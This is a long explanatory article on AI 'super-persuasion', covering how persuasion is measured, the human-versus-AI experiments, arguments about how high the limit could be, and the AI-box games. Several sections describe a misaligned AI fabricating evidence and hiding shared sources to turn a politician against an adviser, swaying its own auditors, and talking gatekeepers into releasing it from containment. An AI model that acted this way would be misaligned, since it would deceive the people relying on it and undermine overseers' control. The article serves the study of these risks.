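# Super-persuasion: whether AI could convince most people of almost any view, and how to detect the ability early

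## What super-persuasion means and how persuasion is measured

Super-persuasion is the supposed ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to reliably move most people to almost any chosen view within one conversation. Nobody has shown that any system can do this. The candidates are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can converse on nearly any subject. These models already change minds in controlled experiments, and the word is sometimes used for that lesser ability. Clark (2026) put "Superpersuasion" in the headline of *Import AI 462*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, which reported that AI had beaten expert humans at persuasion by text. The study it reported, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI persuaders with human ones. A system could win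 every such comparison and still be far from able to convince most people of almost anything.

Definitions of persuasion vary in breadth. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) applies the term to any process in which an AI system shifts its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the shift. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which Google did not want anyone to believe. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses a broader definition that also covers changes to preferences, emotions, attention and identity, and counts relationship-building and the invention of new ideologies as persuasion. Much of what made history's great persuaders formidable fits this broader definition, but very little of it can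 be studied in an experiment. Restricting the term to changing one view in one conversation excludes much of this, but gives researchers something they can measure.

### Five quantities in one definition

The definition combines five quantities: the share of people who end up holding the view, the range of views for which the persuader can achieve this, the size of the shift in each person's agreement, the reliability of the result, and the time it takes. Reliability is how consistent the result is from one audience, subject or attempt to the next. A persuader who wins over 60% of every audience has the same average as one who wins over 95% of one audience and 25% of the next, but only the first can count on a majority in each audience.

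A persuader can do very well on some of these measures and very badly on others. A navigation app can convince nearly every driver, in a second or two, that the road ahead is closed. Its share, reliability and speed are about as good as a persuader's can be, but its range is almost nil because drivers trust it only about roads. A cult recruiter may produce an enormous shift, overturning someone's entire outlook, but needs months to do it and fails with nearly everyone approached. The AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested produced a larger average shift than any of the human experts, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. But those conversations covered ten British policy questions, a narrow range compared with "almost any view", and the average shift is a different measure from the share of people won over.

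The definition does not require a change of view to last. Someone who adopts a view and drops it within days would still count as persuaded, although for most purposes such a brief change would hardly matter. Researchers therefore also have to measure how long the change lasts.

The distinctions are relevant to why people who study catastrophic risks from AI worry about persuasion. One concern is that it could concentrate political power. Hackenburg and colleagues write that influence could flow to the governments, companies and campaigns that can afford the best systems, or to the developers, who could decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might equally help small charities and grassroots campaigns against richer rivals. A small effect on each person can decide a close election if the persuasion reaches a great many people.

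Another concern is that a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could recruit people to move money, operate equipment or vouch for it. A system that can talk to millions of people needs to persuade only a few of them, so the share it persuades hardly matters, but it must persuade those few thoroughly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could also sway the judgement of the people auditing it. Reliability matters most in this case, because the system has to persuade a few specific people and a clumsy attempt might expose it. Burtell and Woodside describe a slower danger, in which persuasive systems become so common that people gradually lose control of their own future. None of these dangers requires all five quantities at their extreme, so a system could do serious harm well before it met the full definition.

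### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from variations on a single design. Hackenburg and colleagues, mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), ran a typical version. The persuadee, the person whose view the persuader will try to change, reads a policy proposal and answers three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The mean of the answers is the starting level of agreement. Software then randomly assigns the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group. A text conversation of two to ten exchanges follows, and the persuadee may leave after the second. The researchers don't tell persuadees whether their partner is human. Afterwards, persuadees answer the same three questions again.

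Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. A control group is needed because ratings also drift for reasons unrelated to persuasion, as when people answer carelessly or reconsider a subject because a survey drew their attention to it. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, in which people had a similar conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuadees who meet an AI persuader go from 40 to 55 while the control group goes from 40 to 41. The persuasive effect is then 14 percentage points, the gap between 55 and 41. The researchers estimate this gap with a regression that predicts each final rating from the initial rating, the issue, the number of conversations the person has already had and the assigned group. The regression also allows for differences between individual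 persuaders and persuadees.

The choice of control changes what the effect means. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which tested written arguments rather than conversation, gave its control group a neutral text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, gave its control group a set of cards to flip over that argued for one side. An effect of zero in that study means that the chatbot was no more persuasive than the cards, which may have been quite persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect something like this happened in their health experiments, where the AI looked weakest and the cards did unusually well.

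A control group can't rule out every other explanation for a measured effect. After fifteen minutes of argument, people may report more agreement out of politeness, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see. People who chatted about a neutral subject don't feel that pressure, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove the bias. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that part of the effect remained when they contacted people again months later, which is hard to explain by politeness. A harder objection to answer with an experiment is that their participants were paid volunteers who were willing to stay and read.

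### From average shifts to majorities

Researchers report results in several units that are easy to confuse. The most common is percentage points of agreement. Some studies divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the mean, to compare results from different scales. A 14-point effect is 0.7 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, but about 0.47 if it is 30.

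The conversion rate, the share of people who opposed a view before the conversation and support it afterwards, comes closer to the ordinary meaning of changing someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues count a similar event, a "belief flip", when someone crosses 50 on the scale in the direction the persuader wanted. They report it as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a flip after talking to the AI divided by the odds after reading the cards. An odds ratio alone doesn't show what share of people flipped, since a ratio of 2 could describe a rise from 1% to 2% of people or from 50% to 67%.

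A made-up example shows how far an average can mislead. Initial agreement with a proposal follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20, so about 23% of people start above 50 and count as supporters. A conversation then raises everyone's agreement by the same amount.

| Shift for everyone (points) | Mean agreement afterwards | Share of people above 50 | Conversion rate among initial opponents |
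|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 23% | – |
| 10 | 45 | 40% | 23% |
| 14 | 49 | 48% | 33% |
| 25 | 60 | 69% | 60% |
| 41 | 76 | 90% | 87% |

The 14-point row is close to the average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for AI, and the 10-point row is close to their estimate for the best individual human. In this imaginary population, the AI is more persuasive than any human but still leaves the proposal just short of a majority. To bring 90% of people above 50, the mean has to rise to about 1.28 standard deviations above the midpoint, or 75.6. That takes a shift of about 41 points, nearly three times the 14-point shift. If the public is more divided, with a standard deviation of 30, the shift needed is about 53 points.

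Real people do not all move by the same amount. An average shift of 14 points could equally mean that 28% of people moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move, which would be a very different ability and a more useful one for someone looking for recruits. The bell curve also puts a few people below 0 or above 100, which are impossible ratings, so the table is only a guide to orders of magnitude. In their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of initial opponents supported the proposal after talking to an AI, well above the 33% in the table. (The table's column for the share above 50 also contains 48%, but this is a coincidence.) The experimental figure may be higher because initial opinions were closer to the midpoint than in the illustration. Shifts also vary from person to person, and some people cross the midpoint on a second rating without any persuasion. Even so, about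 half of the opponents did not support the proposal afterward, and the proposals were far less outlandish than some that "almost any view" would include.

### What human campaigns achieve

These numbers are surprisingly large compared with the effects of professional political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on the mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising of American campaigns, then added nine studies of their own on door-to-door canvassing. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the pooled effect on candidate choice was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, which they regard as effectively zero, and their own canvassing studies also averaged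 zero. Campaigns did better on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, with an average effect of 3.2 points. Contact made many months before an election sometimes moved people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded by later measurements. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. The advertisements shifted favourability by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, and the shift in voting intention was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the largest favourable shift in any week was only 0.43 of a scale point, according to the later *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising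 on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no effect on turnout or on how people viewed the candidates.

The AI figure of 14 is a change in average agreement, whereas the campaign figures, such as 0.13, are percentages of voters who changed their choice, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that AI is a hundred times as persuasive as a campaign. A choice between two parties late in a campaign is also about as settled as opinions get, while many people have barely thought about a given policy proposal. The experimental setting itself accounts for much of the effect, because it secures a stranger's attention for a quarter of an hour, which most campaigns fail to do. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people with no training in persuasion moved agreement by 4.7 points.

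### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

All of these measures record only whether people changed their minds, so they would give the same score to a persuader who gave good reasons and one who told convincing lies. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for distinguishing them. The broadest is influence, which includes coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

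El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Manipulation often involves no falsehood, as when someone plays on another person's guilt.

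Akbulut and colleagues keep this structure but tighten the definitions. They say rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, and nudging changes how the options are presented. They also say that manipulation *deliberately* undermines reasoning, which is hard to apply to AI systems because nobody can observe their intentions. The 2024 definition relies instead on what an output is likely to do, which seems better for measurement.

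Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. The tested model's propensity to manipulate is how often it uses these cues, and its efficacy is how much its attempts change what people believe or do. The two need separate tests because a model may manipulate often but ineffectively. In the policy experiments, explicitly telling the model to use the cues raised the share of responses containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but there was no significant difference in how many people changed their minds.

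Giving reasons and manipulating are easier to tell apart in theory than in conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Selective evidence is a harder case, because an argument can mislead even when every statement in it is true and relevant. This case matters particularly for super-persuasion, because a system that could bring most people to almost any view could persuade one group to accept a proposal and a similar group to reject it. The balance of evidence cannot favour both conclusions, so at least some of the system's success would have to come from something else, such as falsehood, pressure or a one-sided choice of facts.

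### Training a model to persuade

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behavior through post-training, either by giving it examples to imitate or by rewarding the answers they prefer. They often automate the scoring of answers by training a second model, called a reward model. They use its scores to pick the best of several replies or to train the first model further.

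The standard persuasion experiment produces data suited to training a persuasive model, since every conversation comes with a measured change in belief. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment. They also used 56,283 further conversations, on 707 political issues, to build a reward model that predicted at each turn how far the persuadee's belief would move. The UK AI Security Institute now withholds most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because they contain personal data and partly because they could be used, with the record of which conversations worked, to train a persuasive model.

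## Arguments about how persuasive any system could be

Experiments can measure the persuasiveness of only existing systems, so people have argued about the upper limit mostly from theory, history and analogy. These arguments often appeared on blogs and internet forums, some of them years before chatbots could hold a conversation.

### Why the ceiling might be high

Human persuasion is far from optimised. Most people spend very little time practising it, and even a professional canvasser learns from only a few thousand conversations, usually without finding out what the other person believed a month later. An AI system could learn from millions of conversations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave a hypothetical example in 2020 in which a system discovers that people of a certain type become flustered when challenged on a certain philosophical point. If the system then sympathises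 and changes the subject, about half of them accept a related argument a week later, compared with 10% otherwise. No human persuader talks to enough similar people to discover such a sequence.

*Artificial Influence* lists more practical advantages. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, much as a politician might choose among drafts from several speechwriters. It doesn't tire, it can keep talking to people others find exhausting, and it can play a role, such as a therapist, that gives its words authority it hasn't earned. The paper also describes Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private. Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a program. Diplomacy rewards strategy as well as talk, so the win only partly measures persuasion.

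Another argument is that, although any one preacher, salesperson or cult leader fails with most people, perhaps most people could be persuaded by at least one such person. A system that had mastered all their methods, and could tell which one suited each listener, would then succeed with most people even if it were no better than the best human at any single method. But methods don't always transfer between speakers. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *slightly super persuasion will do* points out that words that work for a large, frightening man may not work for someone who looks like a child, or for something the listener knows to be an AI. The commenter's examples are Charles Manson, who controlled followers through drugs and power games as well as talk, and Daryl Davis, who got people to leave the Ku Klux Klan by something more than rational argument.

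Another commenter on the essay treats persuasion as a search problem. If a system could simulate a person accurately, it could try thousands of arguments on the simulation and use only the best one on the real person. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes an accurate simulation, which is the hardest part to achieve. A rough simulation might still help by predicting which of several arguments a certain type of person tends to accept, though the gain would be smaller.

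Manifestos and religious texts have led some readers to kill or die for a cause, even though no speaker was present and the text wasn't tailored to them. These cases show that very large shifts are possible in some people. They are weak evidence of how many people could be moved that far, because nearly everyone who reads a manifesto does nothing, and those who act are often also driven by friends, leaders or grievances.

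The essay takes its evidence from political leaders. Its author had debated a friend who believed that societies adapt to anyone who tries to seize power, much as markets adapt to a profitable trick. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took power anyway, and that an AI could do the same by backing several ambitious people and concentrating on those who made progress. To the objection that such leaders were lucky, the author answers that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and that an AI could wait too. Even if an AI could do this, the argument is about gaining power over years through allies and crises, and it gives little reason to think that Lenin could have persuaded most strangers in an afternoon.

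### Predictions about timing

The best-known prediction comes from a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion "well before" it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and thought this might have some very strange results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) pairs this post with one by Elon Musk from 19 October 2026. Three years after Altman, Musk still placed super-persuasion in the future. He predicted that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" (gaming slang for being defeated in a single blow) and that he might be among them.

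Altman defined neither ability, so whether his prediction has come true depends on what he meant. If superhuman persuasion means changing minds by text better than people do, the first good evidence came within two years. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, reported an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers. The 2026 experiments went further by comparing AI with expert persuaders and measuring real donations to charity as well as opinions, although Clark notes that humans could match the AI systems once the researchers placed artificial constraints on the AI. If Altman meant super-persuasion, the prediction has not come true. Tadepalli sees no sign of even the lesser ability in the 2026 American midterm elections. Altman also said persuasion would come "well before" general intelligence, but nobody can measure that gap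 until AI has achieved both, and general intelligence has no agreed test.

One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* expects superhuman mathematics to arrive long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter reasons that evolution selected for skill at persuasion but hardly at all for skill at proving theorems, so humans should be harder to beat at persuasion. The commenter is not confident in this, because language models already write good legal arguments and persuasive forum posts. Evolution should also have made people good at resisting persuasion, which would lower the limit on how persuasive humans or machines could be. This forecast and Altman's could both be right, since Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence rather than mathematics.

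### Why the ceiling might be low

The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is very confident that no intelligence could compose ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, but his example makes the persuader's task as hard as possible. The message is tiny, the target is on guard, and the act is the one people have most reason to refuse. Changing someone's view of farm subsidies in an hour's conversation would be much easier. Caplan's example does show that intelligence can't make up for every handicap. A chess program far stronger than any human would still lose if it started with few enough pieces, and no one-letter message could persuade anyone of much.

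A single chat limits both what the AI can learn about a person and what it can tell them. In a quarter of an hour someone might type 300 words, or about 1,500 letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so the chat would contain roughly 1,500 bits. Choosing the best of a thousand prepared approaches takes only 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Even if most of what people type is irrelevant, a short chat could reveal which approach suits them. But a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections between its cells, and describing it with just one bit per connection would take more than sixty billion times as much information as the chat contains. The limit therefore rules out control that depends on a detailed model of someone's brain, but not skilful tailoring. A system might also know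 a great deal beforehand, from social media or years of earlier chats.

Brains may also be too unpredictable to steer precisely. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks because tiny differences grow, and a person's reactions may diverge in the same way. Sceptics link this to the idea of a skill ceiling, the point beyond which more ability stops helping, which is very low in noughts and crosses and very high in chess. Ceilings tend to be high in fields with fixed rules, clear results and little noise, and persuasion has none of these. Political forecasting is also noisy, and even the best forecasters beat others only over fairly short horizons. In sales, finding the right customers and making many attempts may matter more than eloquence. However, unpredictability is less of an obstacle in a conversation than for a single prepared message, because the persuader can see from each reply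 whether the last message worked and doesn't have to predict everything in advance.

Finally, someone who feels pressed by a chatbot can close the laptop without embarrassment, whereas walking out on a friend is socially awkward. Much human persuasion also involves an exchange. An employer offers money and status, and a friend offers company, but a chatbot with no resources can offer only words. *Artificial Influence* adds that an AI has no body language to help it earn trust and no first-hand experience, so it cannot have tasted the food at a restaurant it recommends. People may also distrust a new technology or the company that runs it. However, the paper also notes that some people trust machines more than humans, so it is uncertain whether being an AI lowers or raises trust.

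### A ladder from subhuman persuasion to total control

People who disagree about "superhuman persuasion" often have different abilities in mind. Ranking these abilities from weakest to strongest makes it easier to see where they disagree.

At the lowest level of persuasive ability, AI is less persuasive than an ordinary person. Chatbots can clearly explain a well-supported idea and convince people of it, so the open question was whether they would become more persuasive than that. One reason to doubt it is that people never forget they are talking to a machine. Early cinema audiences are said to have flinched at a film of an approaching train, but viewers did not start fleeing as films became more realistic, because they knew they were in a cinema.

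The next level of persuasive ability is that of an ordinary person with a strong interest in the outcome, or of the best salesperson at a local car dealership. Because few people work hard at persuasion, an AI with expert knowledge of every subject could make up for some structural disadvantages. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI has done so in arguments about public policy. These findings are not evidence that a chatbot could succeed with requests that depend on a relationship. A mother, for example, can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day because he cares whether she is disappointed.

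Charismatic leaders have got people to devote their lives to a cause, so it seems possible that an AI could too. It might first win a following by running a company or a government unusually well. However, charisma may depend more on the situation than on the person. Rasputin's hold on the Russian court depended on an isolated empress who believed he could heal her sick son, and less susceptible people at the court had him murdered. Personality cults have also relied on posters, broadcasts and police, none of which a chatbot has by default.

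A system one rung higher would give each person their own version of the charismatic leader, with all the versions working towards the same goal. If the previous rung is possible, this one requires little more than many copies and access to the public. It is less clear how much personalisation would add. Advertisers and religions already adapt their messages to different groups, and if a hundred or so profiles capture most of the differences that matter, tailoring them to each individual would add little. Restricting the system's access to people would also weaken it, if done in time.

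Hypnotic persuasion would make people do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem uncanny to observers. One reason to think it possible is that people sometimes act out of character and can't explain why afterwards. If these episodes follow regular patterns, a system with enough data might find those patterns. Human hypnosis offers little support for the idea, because it works best on suggestible people in a receptive setting, doesn't make them harm themselves, and may be little more than playing along. Techniques that persuade someone who half wants a car to buy one would not necessarily work, even if slightly improved, on someone who doesn't want one at all.

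The most extreme form of persuasion would be arbitrary behavioural control, where a burst of sound makes a listener move an arm an inch to the left or pick up an axe. Every action presumably follows from some state of the brain, so this control would work if the right words or sounds could produce the right state, but nothing known about language suggests that they can.

Super-persuasion doesn't match any one rung of the ladder. It doesn't require control over the body, but it does require a speed and success rate that no charismatic leader has come near. The ladder ranks systems mainly by how deeply they influence people, so a system could reach a high rung with a few vulnerable people but only a low one with everyone else.

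### Could there be adversarial inputs for people?

The best argument for the top two rungs comes from a weakness in artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output. By making the most useful change and repeating the calculation, the attacker can build an adversarial input, which looks harmless but produces the output the attacker wants. For example, a slightly altered photograph of a panda can make a network report a gibbon. With a language model, the attacker can swap words or characters and keep the swaps that make the desired reply more likely. If brains work in a similar way, some sequence of words might have an equally specific effect on a person.

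The method depends on conditions that don't hold for people. The attacker needs to read the network's internal numbers, or at least query it thousands of times, and can reset it after every failure. Nobody can read a brain in that detail or reset it, and a failed attempt makes the person warier. Kokotajlo included such attacks in his list of persuasion tools but presumed they would work only against AI systems, since an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it at leisure.

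An attack that works on one neural network often works on another, especially if the two learned from similar data. By analogy, an AI system might find a weakness by experimenting on millions of people, then exploit it in someone new. But two people who behave alike may differ internally as much as two computers that show identical screens while running different operating systems. An attack on one of those computers will usually fail on the other, and a method of persuasion that works on one person might likewise fail on another.

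There are a few weak precedents in biology for adversarial inputs that work on brains. Researchers have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by shining light on particular brain cells, but only after inserting light-sensitive proteins and exposing the brain. Flashing images can trigger seizures without surgery, but only in the small minority of people with photosensitive epilepsy. A seizure is also a breakdown of ordinary brain activity, which is far easier to cause than a coherent act. Adversarial inputs might make the highest levels of persuasive ability possible, but that seems unlikely.

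### The AI-box experiments

People repeatedly suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, that a dangerous AI could be kept in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate only by text with its makers. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade them to release it. Some people replied that nothing could persuade them, so in 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI, with one of them as the gatekeeper. He would pay the gatekeeper if he could not persuade them to release him.

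Under the rules he later wrote down, the players agree beforehand on a minimum length for their text conversation, and he recommends at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, because the release has to be voluntary. The AI player decides the results of any test within the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply a fictional one that both players treat as real. The gatekeeper settles disputes over the rules, and the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more.

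Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20. He had not yet written the full rules, and only the secrecy and the two-hour minimum were agreed in advance, but he reports that he kept to the AI player's rules anyway. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, played for much higher stakes after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has revealed only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

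Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list at the time that the gatekeepers themselves had announced that they let the AI out, so the outcomes don't depend on his word alone. Two days later, in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he defended keeping the transcripts secret because he wanted to make it harder for people to read them and tell themselves that they wouldn't have been convinced. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. If they became convinced that release was right within the story, the results would be evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to let it out of a real box. But they may have decided that losing a small bet would help to warn the world about AI, and in that case the results wouldn't be evidence about a real box.

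Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are very little data. The gatekeepers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The stakes also seem to have mattered. The gatekeeper who lost the first high-stakes game later wrote that he or she had set out to be indifferent to the money, mainly out of curiosity about the method, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason to win. Other people have played since, including Tuxedage, who reported two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and had won three games and lost three by the end of 2013.

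The games do undermine the argument that people who can't imagine being persuaded are therefore safe. A human changed the minds of at least two such people within one conversation. A much more capable AI might do better, but a real gatekeeper would have more to lose than $20, and could walk away, consult colleagues or be required to get their consent before opening the box. The rules of the games removed all of those defences. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right.

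### An adviser with a good record

These arguments all assume that the persuader has to overcome resistance. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, instead considers an AI that people have good reason to believe. It assumes AI systems that outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely and are trying to convince people of particular falsehoods.

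The essay's main example is a busy politician whose AI tries to turn the politician against a longtime adviser. The AI once warned of problems in an infrastructure bill, the politician ignored the warning, and emergency repairs cost $40 million. Now the AI mentions that the adviser may be disloyal. Over the next month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents write in demanding the opposite of what the adviser recommends. The AI has fabricated or amplified much of this. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's favour, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

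An example with invented numbers shows how this could work on a careful person. Suppose the politician starts with a 2% suspicion that the adviser is disloyal, then sees six pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. If the six are independent, they multiply the odds by 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, and the probability rises to about 94%. If all six repeat one claim by the AI, they should count once, and the probability should rise only to about 6%. A politician who doesn't know that the six share a source would reason the same way in both cases and reach 94%, and an AI that filters someone's information is well placed to hide the shared source.

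The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to reach the people who matter. The essay replies that adoption is already under way. In January 2026 the American defence secretary announced plans to put leading AI models on every network in his department, and legislative staff use chatbots to summarise bills and prepare for debates. This shows that AI can reach officials, but not yet that they defer to it.

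Another objection is that people stubbornly resist beliefs they have no incentive to hold. The essay replies that people have an incentive to trust a very capable adviser, whatever the particular claim. Someone who has done well by listening to the AI will expect to do well by listening again, and colleagues who use the same AI will agree with it. The AI can also present a claim so that it fits what the person already believes. Checking the AI's claims would protect people, but the essay predicts that few officials will make the effort and that those who do will fall behind faster-moving rivals.

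The remaining objection is that somebody, perhaps a rival AI, will expose the lie. The essay responds with examples of false beliefs that have survived correction, such as tobacco executives' long insistence that smoking was safe. (Those executives had money at stake, which makes them a poor model for someone who has simply been misinformed.) A rival AI would need both a motive and an opportunity to expose the lie. Even then, a politician who trusted both systems might dismiss their disagreement as an ordinary error. The essay suggests placing AI systems with conflicting goals where they can check each other, and avoiding large memory banks that would let copies of one system coordinate across a government.

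A commenter compares such systems to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the importance of their own field without bringing down democracies. The commenter thinks the real danger is the temptation to defer to a more competent system, and that calling this persuasion is misleading. The author concedes that the AI may not need to be very good at persuasion, but argues that it would control far more of a politician's information than any human adviser does.

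The commenter seems right about the word "super-persuasion", because its definition requires a single conversation, while this route takes weeks or months and runs through colleagues, reports and emails as well as chats. The author also expects it to work for "slightly crazy" claims but not for 1 + 1 = 3. It could still do much of the harm that people fear from super-persuasion, and it would require less ability. The standard experiment would miss it, because an AI that talks to a stranger for 15 minutes has no record to draw on.

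### Persuasion tools and gradual loss of control

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay describes persuasion as a set of tools, most of which already existed in a weak form. Some analyse audiences and test messages, some choose what appears in people's news feeds, and some talk to people directly. A "coach" would listen to a conversation between two humans and advise one of them on what to say next. He also considered drugs that make people more suggestible. He argued that the AI tools might become powerful before AI matched humans in general, because they don't require general intelligence and can learn quickly from a whole population. Beth Barnes similarly argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasion suits machine learning because large amounts of feedback are easy to collect.

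Kokotajlo expected slow progress and improving defences, with only a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. But he thought even small improvements in persuasion tools would matter. If a tool lets each person pass an idea on to 10% more people, the twentieth round of spreading reaches 1.1<sup>20</sup>, or nearly seven, times as many new people as it otherwise would. This assumes that there are always new people to reach and that no rival has the same tool. If only some groups have good tools, he expected fewer and more powerful ideologies, each better at keeping its members.

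*Artificial Influence*, by Burtell and Woodside, considers what would happen if AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of humans and spread without regulation. People's beliefs would come to resemble the systems' output, and so might depend on the small group who run them. Automated accounts could also make an unpopular view look common, which would sway people who tend to agree with those around them. The market would offer only partial protection, because a company loses customers if its chatbot states obvious falsehoods but has much less to lose from plausible ones that customers never detect.

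## Experiments on how far one conversation moves people

The first experiments to compare language models with human persuaders found little difference between them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the seven direct comparisons available by May 2025 that met its inclusion criteria. The studies had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 estimates. The pooled Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between the AI and human groups in standard deviations and corrects for small samples, was 0.02 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the AI's average lead was 0.4 points, with an interval from a 1-point deficit to a 1.8-point lead.

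The studies disagreed far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies. Tadepalli attributes most of it to the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, and thinks this explains why newer models in live conversation have pulled ahead. That may well be true, but the meta-analysis only weakly supports it. Hölbling and colleagues found no clear effect for any of the three factors alone. The factors explain most of the variation only in a combined regression, which estimates six numbers from 12 results. With the other factors held constant, that regression also rates GPT-3 as more persuasive than its successor GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the regression may be fitting noise.

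The mix of studies matters more. About 40% of the participants read short messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old in 2025. Nearly half came from a single study that compared a Claude chatbot with campaign advertising. Rough parity therefore fairly describes early models and one-off messages, but it is little evidence about a recent model that can reply.

### Persuaders with money at stake

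One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had already found AI more persuasive than humans. It is the quiz experiment that Clark reported in 2025. Earlier comparisons had often used human persuaders with no particular reason to try hard, which could make the AI look better by comparison. Liu and colleagues paid persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, and paid quiz takers for correct answers.

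Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events. Of the 888 quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 worked alone. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

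Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. A persuader who typed nothing would score about 50%, which makes both figures look high. If people working alone choose the right answer with probability *p*, a silent persuader would succeed with probability *p* when assigned the right answer and 1 − *p* when assigned the wrong one, which averages to one half. Relative to that baseline, Claude shifted about 17.5 answers in every hundred and the humans about 10.

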